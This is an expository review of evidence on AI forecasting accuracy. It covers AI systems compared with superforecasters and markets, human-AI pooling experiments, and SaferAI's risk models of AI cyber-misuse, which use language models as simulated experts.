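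In October 2025, superforecasters led with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. (The published scores include a constant that puts them back on the usual scale.) The leading models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. Bastani and colleagues used this trend to project that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

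Slightly sooner than that, in July 2026, the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. For each system, it tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided *p*-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would put it at least this far behind them 41% of the time. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it, and the last three are also compatible with systems somewhat less accurate than superforecasters. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters. AI systems had already caught up on dataset questions in May.

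The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical link between those predictions and newer forecasts becomes less reliable over time. It added that the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that rankings could change as more questions resolved. It concluded that the results were more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than outperforming them.

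### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* (July 2026) still makes some fair criticisms of the comparison. The AI systems have kept improving, while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in July 2024. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, but in that exercise they worked largely alone and had little chance to update. In IARPA's tournament, teams did better than individuals.

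However, the human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, so it already benefits from pooling. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October post complained that this made the comparison unfair to the machines, but that complaint does not apply to Cassi's system, which is itself an ensemble. In this respect, the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters seems reasonably fair, although a human team that could discuss the questions might have done better.

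Good Judgment also objects to the questions. It says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks with little data, while ForecastBench's market questions have included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), some superforecasters similarly said in a survey by the institute that AI has an advantage on data-heavy questions about weather, sport and finance. One added that if enough AI systems took part, one would eventually beat the human score by chance.

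Good Judgment has fairly weak evidence that its own forecasters are still better than AI systems. It cites a *Financial Times* test on past US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market stayed in the low 90s, and the cut happened. This shows some independence from the market, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% reduced the squared error by only 0.0064, and would have been a large error if the cut had not happened.

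More recently, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) compared Good Judgment's forecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races in November 2026. On the day before the election, the forecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101 (lower is better). These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was unfinished. The comparison included no AI forecaster. The 16 races also provide less evidence than 16 independent events would, because a national swing affects them all. Superforecasters gave Democrats better chances than the market did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three.

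### Does anyone beat the market price?

The most important objection is that AI systems may copy market prices, which would make them useless where no market exists. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this using 423,396 resolved forecasts from ForecastBench's public data. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the paper's account of the benchmark's rules matches that of Bastani and colleagues, and its main scores follow from the formulas it gives. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

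The 527 tests compare each entry with a more accurate market price than the one forecasters saw, although Dominus describes it as the price they saw. The adjusted score is zero for someone who matches the market price on the day forecasts are due, and the tests measure how far each entry's score is from zero. The price shown to forecasters was about ten days older. Over 3,175 questions, it had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.077 for the later price. An entry could therefore be more accurate than the price shown to forecasters and still fail the test.

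Dominus also calculated that a forecaster who submitted the older price unchanged would score 70.9 on the Brier Index, ForecastBench's 0–100 scale. The index is 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the adjusted Brier score, so answering 50% to every question gives 50. Three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored 70.9 or less on market questions, so most AI forecasters did not improve on the price they saw. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and the best AI system, Cassi's, scored 76.6, so both probably did improve on it.

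Cassi's lead probably includes some luck. Without the correction for multiple tests, its system beat even the later price with a *p*-value of 0.004, compared with 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus argues that neither result needs the correction, because other people had singled out both Cassi's system and the superforecasters before the analysis. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was near the top of the same leaderboard, and the best of several hundred entries are likely to owe their rank to luck as well as skill. The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, since it depends on only 57 resolved market questions.

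Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench ran its own plain models, without search tools, on the same questions with and without the price. Their typical score was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, barely above the score for always answering 50%. Systems that search the web can do better than that when they aren't given a price, but they may also find a newer price online. A forecast close to the market price could come from copying or from independent research, and the scores don't show which.

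The scale also makes comparisons over time difficult. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) reported scores on market questions of 80.3 for superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6 with the same forecasts, because the index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions, which had risen. Rankings on any one day are still valid.

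The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026. Until the questions in that round resolve, its comparison depends on forecasts that 39 people made on one day in July 2024.

### Live contests between people and bots

Metaculus's matches avoid several of these problems because people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring match, which used 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts, though they may have had slightly more recent news. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck in the match did not affect the selection. It generally used each team's median forecast.

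The score for each question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome and *h* is the probability that the team of professionals gave to it. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals', and a score of −1 means it was about 1% lower.

| Match | Bot team's average score | Significant win for professionals? |
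|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Good Judgment wrote in July 2026, before the 2026 results were out, that professionals had led every match by a large margin. The 95% confidence interval for the spring match was −4.87 to 2.37. For the summer match, Wilson's *p*-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Either side could therefore still have a modest advantage, but not one as large as 20 points.

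Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and in summer professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Part of the spring lead arose because the ranking adds up points over all questions and bots left some unanswered. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-highest average score but came 15th because it answered only 71 questions.

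In spring the bot team did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0), but better on numeric questions (+3.5). This fits the view that machines forecast best where there is plenty of data, but the samples are too small to confirm it.

The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting contest with about 50 questions each season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI, Preseen-Chestnut, came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these contests to exhibition matches rather than strict tests. Luck plays a large part in the results. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through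 the summer, and Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to about 40th.

Cup rankings can also overstate the bots' skill, because many people answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus's plain bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but it was also 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

It is not clear how much further AI forecasters can improve. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. The results so far fit this prediction, but they would look the same if AI were about to overtake people. Another year or two of matches between AI and people should show which is right.

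### Which questions the evidence covers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from precisely worded questions whose answers become public within weeks or months. They cover elections, prices, official statistics, company announcements, sport and similar subjects. Some are relevant to AI risk. One question in the spring match's tournament was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and it was. AI forecasters should therefore be useful for anticipating near-term laws, product releases and other developments that might serve as warning signs.

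Catastrophes are much further from what the contests test. They lack past cases and usually have no reliable market price. The contests also ask too few questions to check very low probabilities. Suppose a bot gives 99 unrelated events a 1% chance each. If it is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance of each is 0.1%, the chance that none will happen rises to 91%. Seeing none of them happen would therefore do little to show which figure was better.

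Choosing measures against a risk also requires conditional forecasts, such as how likely a disaster would be with and without a new law. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Alexander had earlier asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they put its chances at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander doubted both figures, partly because AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters.

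## Do people and machines forecast better together than apart?

People and machines sometimes forecast better together than apart, but usually only by a few percent. Pooling their forecasts tends to help when the two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes, and it can hurt when the machine is much more accurate. AI assistants have made individual people more accurate, but the main experiment on this did not test whether those people forecast better than the assistant alone.

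### Three tests of pooling

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) combined forecasts from an AI system from the investment firm Bridgewater with prediction market prices. They used one set of 1,610 questions from 322 markets on politics, economics and AI that resolved in April and May 2025, and another of 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench. For each set, they averaged the AI forecast and the market price, with weights chosen to minimize the Brier score. They scored each question using weights fitted to the others. The system's language models are now more than a year old.

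*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined language models' forecasts with existing forecasts on 4,974 past questions. The existing forecasts came from markets, crowds of forecasters or, for about a tenth of the questions, statistical models. The four language models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, were freely downloadable, had no search tools and are much weaker than today's best. The study used earlier questions to estimate how much weight to give the language models alongside each source.

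*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* describes a contest to rank 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter by how much money they would raise. People and models ranked the projects in autumn 2025, during the fundraising. A group of 346 managers produced one ranking between them, and three MBA-trained investors each produced their own. The researchers then combined the best investor's ranking with that of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They scored each ranking by its correlation with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

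| Test | Existing forecast or person alone | Machine alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 harder market questions (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| 76 easier market questions (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| 4,974 questions from several sources (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| 30 Kickstarter projects (rank correlation, higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

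On the harder market questions, the AI was less accurate than the market, but a combined forecast that gave the AI a third of the weight scored about 4% better than the market alone. The scores imply a correlation of about 0.82 between the AI's errors and the market's. Adding a less accurate forecaster helps if this correlation is below the ratio of the more accurate forecaster's error size to the less accurate one's, which here was 0.94. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's weight was 0.12 to 0.47, so its forecasts probably contained some information that the price did not reflect. The interval may be too narrow, though, because the researchers asked about each market on five dates, and all five questions share one outcome.

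On the easier questions, the combination did worse than the AI alone. This cannot happen on the questions used to fit the weights, because the fit could give the market zero weight. The worse result therefore comes from estimating the weights from only 76 questions. The AI had probably also used the market price already, since its score matches the one it got with the price in its prompt, not the 0.085 it got without the price.

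In the Kickstarter contest, Gemini was too far ahead of the investor for a simple average to help. If two rankings have correlations *a* and *b* with the truth and *c* with each other, their average has a correlation with the truth of about (*a* + *b*)/√(2 + 2*c*). The combined score of 0.67 implies that *c* was about 0.58, but the average would have beaten Gemini only if *c* had been below about 0.29. Even ideal weights would have left the score at about 0.74, because the investor's ranking added almost nothing to Gemini's.

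With only 30 projects, even the gap between the investor and Gemini fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.063). Everyone also received the same 500-word summaries, which left people little chance to use private knowledge about a project.

### Where a machine adds most to a crowd

In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, the best model alone had 25% more error than the existing forecasts. Adding the models' forecasts to the existing ones still reduced the error by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%), because the models' forecasts tended to differ from the existing ones in the direction of the truth.

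The models helped most where few people had taken part. They received about 20% of the weight in the combined forecast in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, compared with 3% in the quarter with the most. The combination reduced the error by about 7% on the forecasting site INFER, 5% on the play-money market Manifold, and under 1% on Polymarket, where people bet real money. The Polymarket reduction was indistinguishable from zero. Large crowds may already have found most of what a model can add, but questions that attract many participants could also differ from the others in other ways.

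The models' measured benefit fell by roughly half when they received the existing forecast before making their own. Anyone who plans to pool forecasts should therefore collect the machine's forecast before giving the machine anyone else's.

These results come from questions whose outcomes were already known. Tiwari and colleagues used only models whose training data ended at least a month before each question's forecast date, but this does not rule out leakage. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size, but its confidence interval included zero.

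Questions about AI risk often attract few specialists, so a machine might add more there than on a busy market. But the method needs resolved questions to set its weights, and there are none about AI catastrophe. It does not use the models at all until it has 150 resolved questions.

### When people can outvote the machine

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a voting rule for yes-or-no judgements. A person and a machine decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides. If each person is right with probability *p*, the machine is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent, the rule is right with probability *p*² + 2*pq*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.75, this is about 0.81, which is higher than for the machine alone (0.75) or a majority vote of three people (0.78).

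Real mistakes are not independent. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to six existing datasets: two on diagnosing skin cancer, two on geopolitical forecasting, and one each on spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. In all six, the rule beat the three-person vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and needed 28–44% fewer human decisions, but the machine alone beat the rule.

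This is discouraging for human oversight. Under the rule, the machine's answer stands unless two people both reject it. Because the machine alone did better, it must have been right more often than the people when both of them rejected its answer. However, the people could not discuss the case or examine the machine's reasons, and might have done better if they could.

More elaborate ways of combining judgements can do better. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical diagnosis by Zöller and colleagues as evidence that people and AI can correct each other's mistakes when those mistakes differ. The study weighted the members of its mixed groups, which requires much more past data than a simple vote.

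### Giving people an AI assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people recruited online to forecast the answers to six numerical questions, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that December (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group had GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to forecast like a superforecaster. Another had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast. GPT-4-Turbo is now several generations out of date.

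The table gives average errors on a common scale, where lower is better. The "crowd" columns use each group's median, which the researchers took as a measure of the group's collective accuracy.

| Assistant | Individuals, all six questions | Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | Crowd, all six questions | Crowd, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster instructions | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
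| Overconfident instructions | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Compared with the control group, individuals' errors were 24% lower with the superforecaster assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one. (*From Prediction to Foresight* gives the gain as 23%.) One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected the result, possibly because some people confused computing power with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, errors were 41% and 29% lower, respectively. The researchers decided to try leaving it out only after seeing the data.

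The overconfident assistant's own forecasts were much worse than the superforecaster assistant's. For example, it overestimated the number of refugees and migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecaster assistant. People who used the overconfident assistant still did better than the control group, so the benefit cannot have come only from copying accurate forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think more carefully. A simpler possibility is that both versions of GPT-4-Turbo may have given people a rough idea of how large the answer should be. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the control group's chatbot was weaker and also did not provide forecasts.

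When the Bitcoin question is excluded, the overconfident assistant reduced individuals' average error from 0.67 to 0.47 but raised the crowd's error from 0.15 to 0.28. It may have kept some people from making wild guesses while moving many others towards the same wrong answer, and averaging cannot correct an error that people share. An organisation that gives its forecasters an assistant should check the accuracy of the group's forecast as well as each person's.

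Every group in the experiment had a chatbot, so the results do not show how much better people forecast with AI than without it. The researchers also did not score GPT-4-Turbo on the same scale as the people, so the model alone might have done just as well. The gain was about the same for more and less skilled forecasters, though the researchers judged skill from only three short questions.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at this scale with models from 2025 or 2026, and the newer evidence is mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites a 2026 experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about strategic decisions but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when they had little time. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* makes both of the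 missing comparisons, but with too few teams to show much about any one model.

### Wider evidence on mixed teams

IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested both pooling and assistance, using statistical models rather than language models. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin et al., 2023), 1,085 people used the SAGE system to forecast 398 real-world questions over eight months. The system as a whole was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine forecasts. The paper also reports that skilled forecasters did better when they could see machine forecasts than when they saw only historical data, and that adding machine forecasts to the pool made the pooled forecast more accurate.

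This is good evidence that the machines improved people's forecasts, but it does not show that adding people improved on the machines alone. Berger and colleagues used 52 questions from the competition as one of their six datasets, and on those questions the statistical model did better alone than when two people could outvote it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human-AI combinations with people alone and with AI alone across 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, the combinations did not outperform whichever of the two did better alone. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they provide little evidence about current language models.

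A later reanalysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argues that this result is too pessimistic because most of the studies gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants whether their answers had been right. They tended to beat both the person alone and the AI alone when people got this feedback along with explanations of the AI's answers, but tended to do worse than the better of the two when people got explanations without feedback. The studies being compared also differ in many other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the difference.

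If it did, the finding matters for AI risk, because an expert who reads an AI's account of how a catastrophe might happen gets no feedback on whether the explanation is right. People who forecast elections or product releases with an AI get that feedback within months.

### What people still add when machines match them

Schoenegger and colleagues warn that the benefit of keeping people involved in forecasting could be temporary, as it was in chess. Between about 1994 and 2004, people could help chess computers play better, but after that the computers were too strong for human help to matter. One difference is that forecasters often have private information, whereas both chess players can see the whole board.

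Some indirect evidence suggests that people's information still matters. In the test by Alur and colleagues, the market price received two-thirds of the weight, so it contained information that the AI had missed. Douven found that his crowd of language models had about twice the market's Brier score, even after he allowed for the market's newer information. He attributes the gap to repeated trading, which combines knowledge scattered among many people. Neither study measured what the traders knew. Employees of AI companies know about unreleased models and internal incidents that no web search would find, so they could probably improve a machine's forecasts, but none of these studies tested this.

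People may also be better at choosing which questions to ask. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* argues that where machines judge better, people contribute most by framing questions, gathering information and acting on the answers. It warns of an "augmentation trap", in which a final human review makes good machine forecasts worse. The contest provides some support for this warning, but it did not test the proposed division of work, because the researchers chose the question and prepared the information. AI forecasters already write their own sub-questions, so people may not keep this advantage.

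The evidence suggests that whether people catch a machine's errors depends on the task. In the six datasets, people who could overrule the machine's answer made the results worse. But the people who checked the AI-drafted RAND report caught its invented references, an error that anyone can confirm by looking up the source. People may therefore be more useful for checking the facts behind a machine's forecast than for adjusting its probability.

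## How can people and machines estimate a risk by breaking it into parts?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, but people and machines can estimate how likely the steps leading to one are. A risk model breaks a harmful event into steps and quantities, assigns a number to each, and combines the numbers into an overall estimate. People can then check one assumption at a time, which is often easier than judging a machine's final probability.

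Nuclear engineers developed the approach. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system from the chances of smaller failures.

In December 2025 the organisation SaferAI applied the approach to cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack, and estimated how much AI would increase the yearly damage. They call this increase uplift. Language models acting as simulated experts made the estimates for all nine risk models. Nine human experts also made them for one of the risk models, so the two groups' estimates can be compared for that one.

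### SaferAI's six steps

The modellers start by choosing scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario as a combination of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The modellers' lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep only those that are realistic, have been common in the past and are likely to get worse with AI. The nine scenarios in the cyberattack study range from amateurs sending phishing emails to governments spying with malware that changes its own code.

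The second step is to break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. To estimate the chance of success, the modellers break an attack into steps, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and moving from one computer to the next. They take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 groups. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the modellers estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones worked, then multiply the probabilities together.

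Third, the modellers estimate a baseline, the yearly damage without useful help from AI. They draw on incident reports, data from police and security companies, and past cases, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer. Reviewers also cannot supply unpublished data, and attackers rarely publicise their failures.

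Fourth, they choose indicators of what an AI model can do. The cyberattack study used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from schemes that pay people to report them. To limit the work, the researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark.

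The fifth step connects these tasks to the risk. For each of the five tasks, experts imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task but none harder, where "reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. They then estimate each factor for attackers who have full access to that model. Together, these estimates give a curve that relates benchmark results to risk. When a company releases a new AI model, anyone can find the hardest task the model reliably solves and read the risk off the curve, without assembling another panel.

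An earlier SaferAI pilot illustrates such a curve. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts raised this to 30–35% with the AI models of early 2025, and to 40–65% with a model that could solve all of Cybench. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

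In the last step, a simulation, a program turns each expert's best guess and range for each factor into a probability distribution. It then picks an expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's distributions and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this thousands of times shows how uncertain the yearly damage is. Because each repetition uses only one expert's estimates, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high results, which would disappear if the program averaged the experts first.

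### How the experts made their estimates

In a Delphi study, experts usually give written reasons with their estimates, and the facilitator's summary between rounds includes the reasons for outlying estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months. One US study of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years.

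SaferAI used a variant called IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Experts make private estimates, discuss them openly and then make new private estimates, which a formula combines. They use the discussion to share evidence and clear up ambiguous wording, and do not have to agree. Answering privately afterwards should reduce the pressure to conform that Dalkey saw in face-to-face groups, although the experts still know what the others think.

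For the cyberattack study, SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered a criminal group that breaks into a small company, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. For each factor and benchmark task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Superforecasters ran the online discussion. The model has ten factors and each benchmark has five tasks, so each expert had to make about 50 of these estimates, with reasons, in each round. This took weeks or months, so SaferAI did not do the same for the other eight scenarios.

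The experts varied in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. A wide range is usually sensible for someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance of their best guess from the group's mean averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline.

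### How small changes add up

The factors multiply, so modest changes can have a large combined effect. In an invented example, an attack has five steps, each with a 0.6 chance of success without AI and 0.7 with it.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 24 | 1.2-fold |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 100 | 130 | 1.3-fold |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.6⁵ = 7.8% | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% | 2.2-fold |
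| Damage from each success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1-fold |
| Expected damage each year | $156 million | $577 million | 3.7-fold |

No single estimate rises by more than 30%, but the expected damage nearly quadruples because the increases multiply. Errors in the estimates multiply too. If AI raised the probability of each step only to 0.65, the expected damage would rise 2.6-fold instead.

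SaferAI estimated that the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, partly because most came from simulated experts.

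### How simulated experts differed from human ones

SaferAI's simulated experts were five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model now more than a year old. Each copy's instructions gave it a different professional background. They answered in a single round because a second round had made little difference in an early trial. On the ransomware scenario, their estimates differed from those of the nine human experts in four ways.

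The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Even differences this small can matter when there are many steps. If the simulated experts put each of five steps 6% too low, their estimate of the chance of a successful attack would be 27% too low. If some estimates are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel.

Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Because the quantities are multiplied together, two that are each 70% lower make the total 91% lower. This helps explain why the human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but the comparison suggests that the results for the other eight scenarios might have been much higher if people had made the estimates.

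The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another and were less uncertain overall. Lower uncertainty can reduce the expected damage even if every best guess stays the same. For quantities, SaferAI's simulation calculates the mean as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values. Suppose an expert's best guess for the damage from an attack is $1 million. If the possible values run from $0.5 million to $10 million, the mean is about $2.4 million. If they run only from $0.8 million to $1.5 million, the mean is $1.05 million.

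This effect probably helps explain the strange result that the best AI models of the time appeared to reduce the expected damage in two scenarios, government spying and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that poor AI advice might slow skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which would lower the mean even if AI made no difference.

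Finally, some of the simulated experts' estimates fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is inconsistent, because their instructions said that the imagined AI model could also solve every easier task. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that some improvements in AI make attacks less harmful. The simulated experts may have reacted to how relevant each task seemed to the attack, or the researchers may have ranked the tasks wrongly. The human experts gave estimates that rose more steadily, but they saw all five tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise their answers from task to task.

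### Testing simulated experts with Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz automated the whole Delphi procedure. Five simulated experts with different backgrounds each give an estimate, a range and reasons. Another language model acts as facilitator, summarising the answers without naming anyone. The experts then revise their answers. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Claude Opus 4.1. At that price, an analyst can rerun a study whenever the evidence changes.

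To measure accuracy, the researchers took three cybersecurity benchmarks, each with published scores for 10 to 23 AI agents, then hid one score at a time and had the panel estimate it from the others. For GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, the correlation between the estimates and the true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. These tests used one round without feedback, so they are evidence about the simulated experts but not about the Delphi procedure.

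Lorenz and Fritz then withheld information to see what the estimates depended on. The table compares the average correlation when the panel saw only unlabelled numbers with that when it also saw the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark. For BountyBench, these figures are calculated separately for finding, exploiting and patching flaws. The overall correlation on that benchmark was higher, partly because the panel knew that AI agents are much better at patching flaws than at finding them.

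| Benchmark | Numbers only | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The correlations are negative because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores. A panel that guesses close to this average will therefore guess low when the hidden score is high.

Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, while descriptions of the benchmarks alone barely helped. The panel was therefore using what it knew about how capable each AI model was. It was not just recalling memorised scores, since its errors on Cybench were about three to four times as large when it had to recall the scores without seeing any others. But knowing which AI models are more capable is different from knowing how many criminals would use them, so the panel may be less accurate when estimating the rest of a risk model.

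The panel's ranges were much less reliable than its best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating them as confidence intervals. Using them that way in a risk model would often give too little weight to extreme outcomes, which matter most for catastrophes.

Giving the simulated experts different backgrounds also produced little disagreement. In the repeat of the ransomware study, backgrounds changed the first-round probabilities by only 2.4 percentage points on average, and feedback reduced this difference to 0.5. Switching to a different language model changed the probabilities by 4.8 points, and feedback barely reduced that difference. An analyst who wants to gauge an estimate's uncertainty should compare estimates from different models before giving the models any feedback.

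The choice of model mattered most for quantities. The table shows the median estimates for an AI model that can solve the hardest of the five tasks. The last row is the product of the two medians, which gives a rough number of attacks.

| Quantity | Baseline | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
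| Attacks each year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Using Opus 4.1 instead of GPT-5.1 would multiply the estimated number of attacks by 19. Both models gave similar reasons for expecting a limit, such as law enforcement and a shortage of victims, but their estimates of that limit were very different. Opus's estimates were also well above those of the human experts, whereas those of SaferAI's simulated experts had been lower, so no single correction would fix every model's estimates.

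### A gap that came from ambiguous wording

One disagreement between the human and simulated experts came from how they read a question, not from their views on AI. The experts' worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment is $550,000. The experts then had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which was a reasonable reading of the question. But the risk model already included the payment rate elsewhere, so using $165,000 would have counted that rate twice.

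Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning. They clarified the question and ran it again. For the easiest task, every simulated expert then gave a figure within 6% of $550,000. The misreading lowers the estimate by exactly 70%, so it may also explain some of the gap SaferAI found between human and simulated experts.

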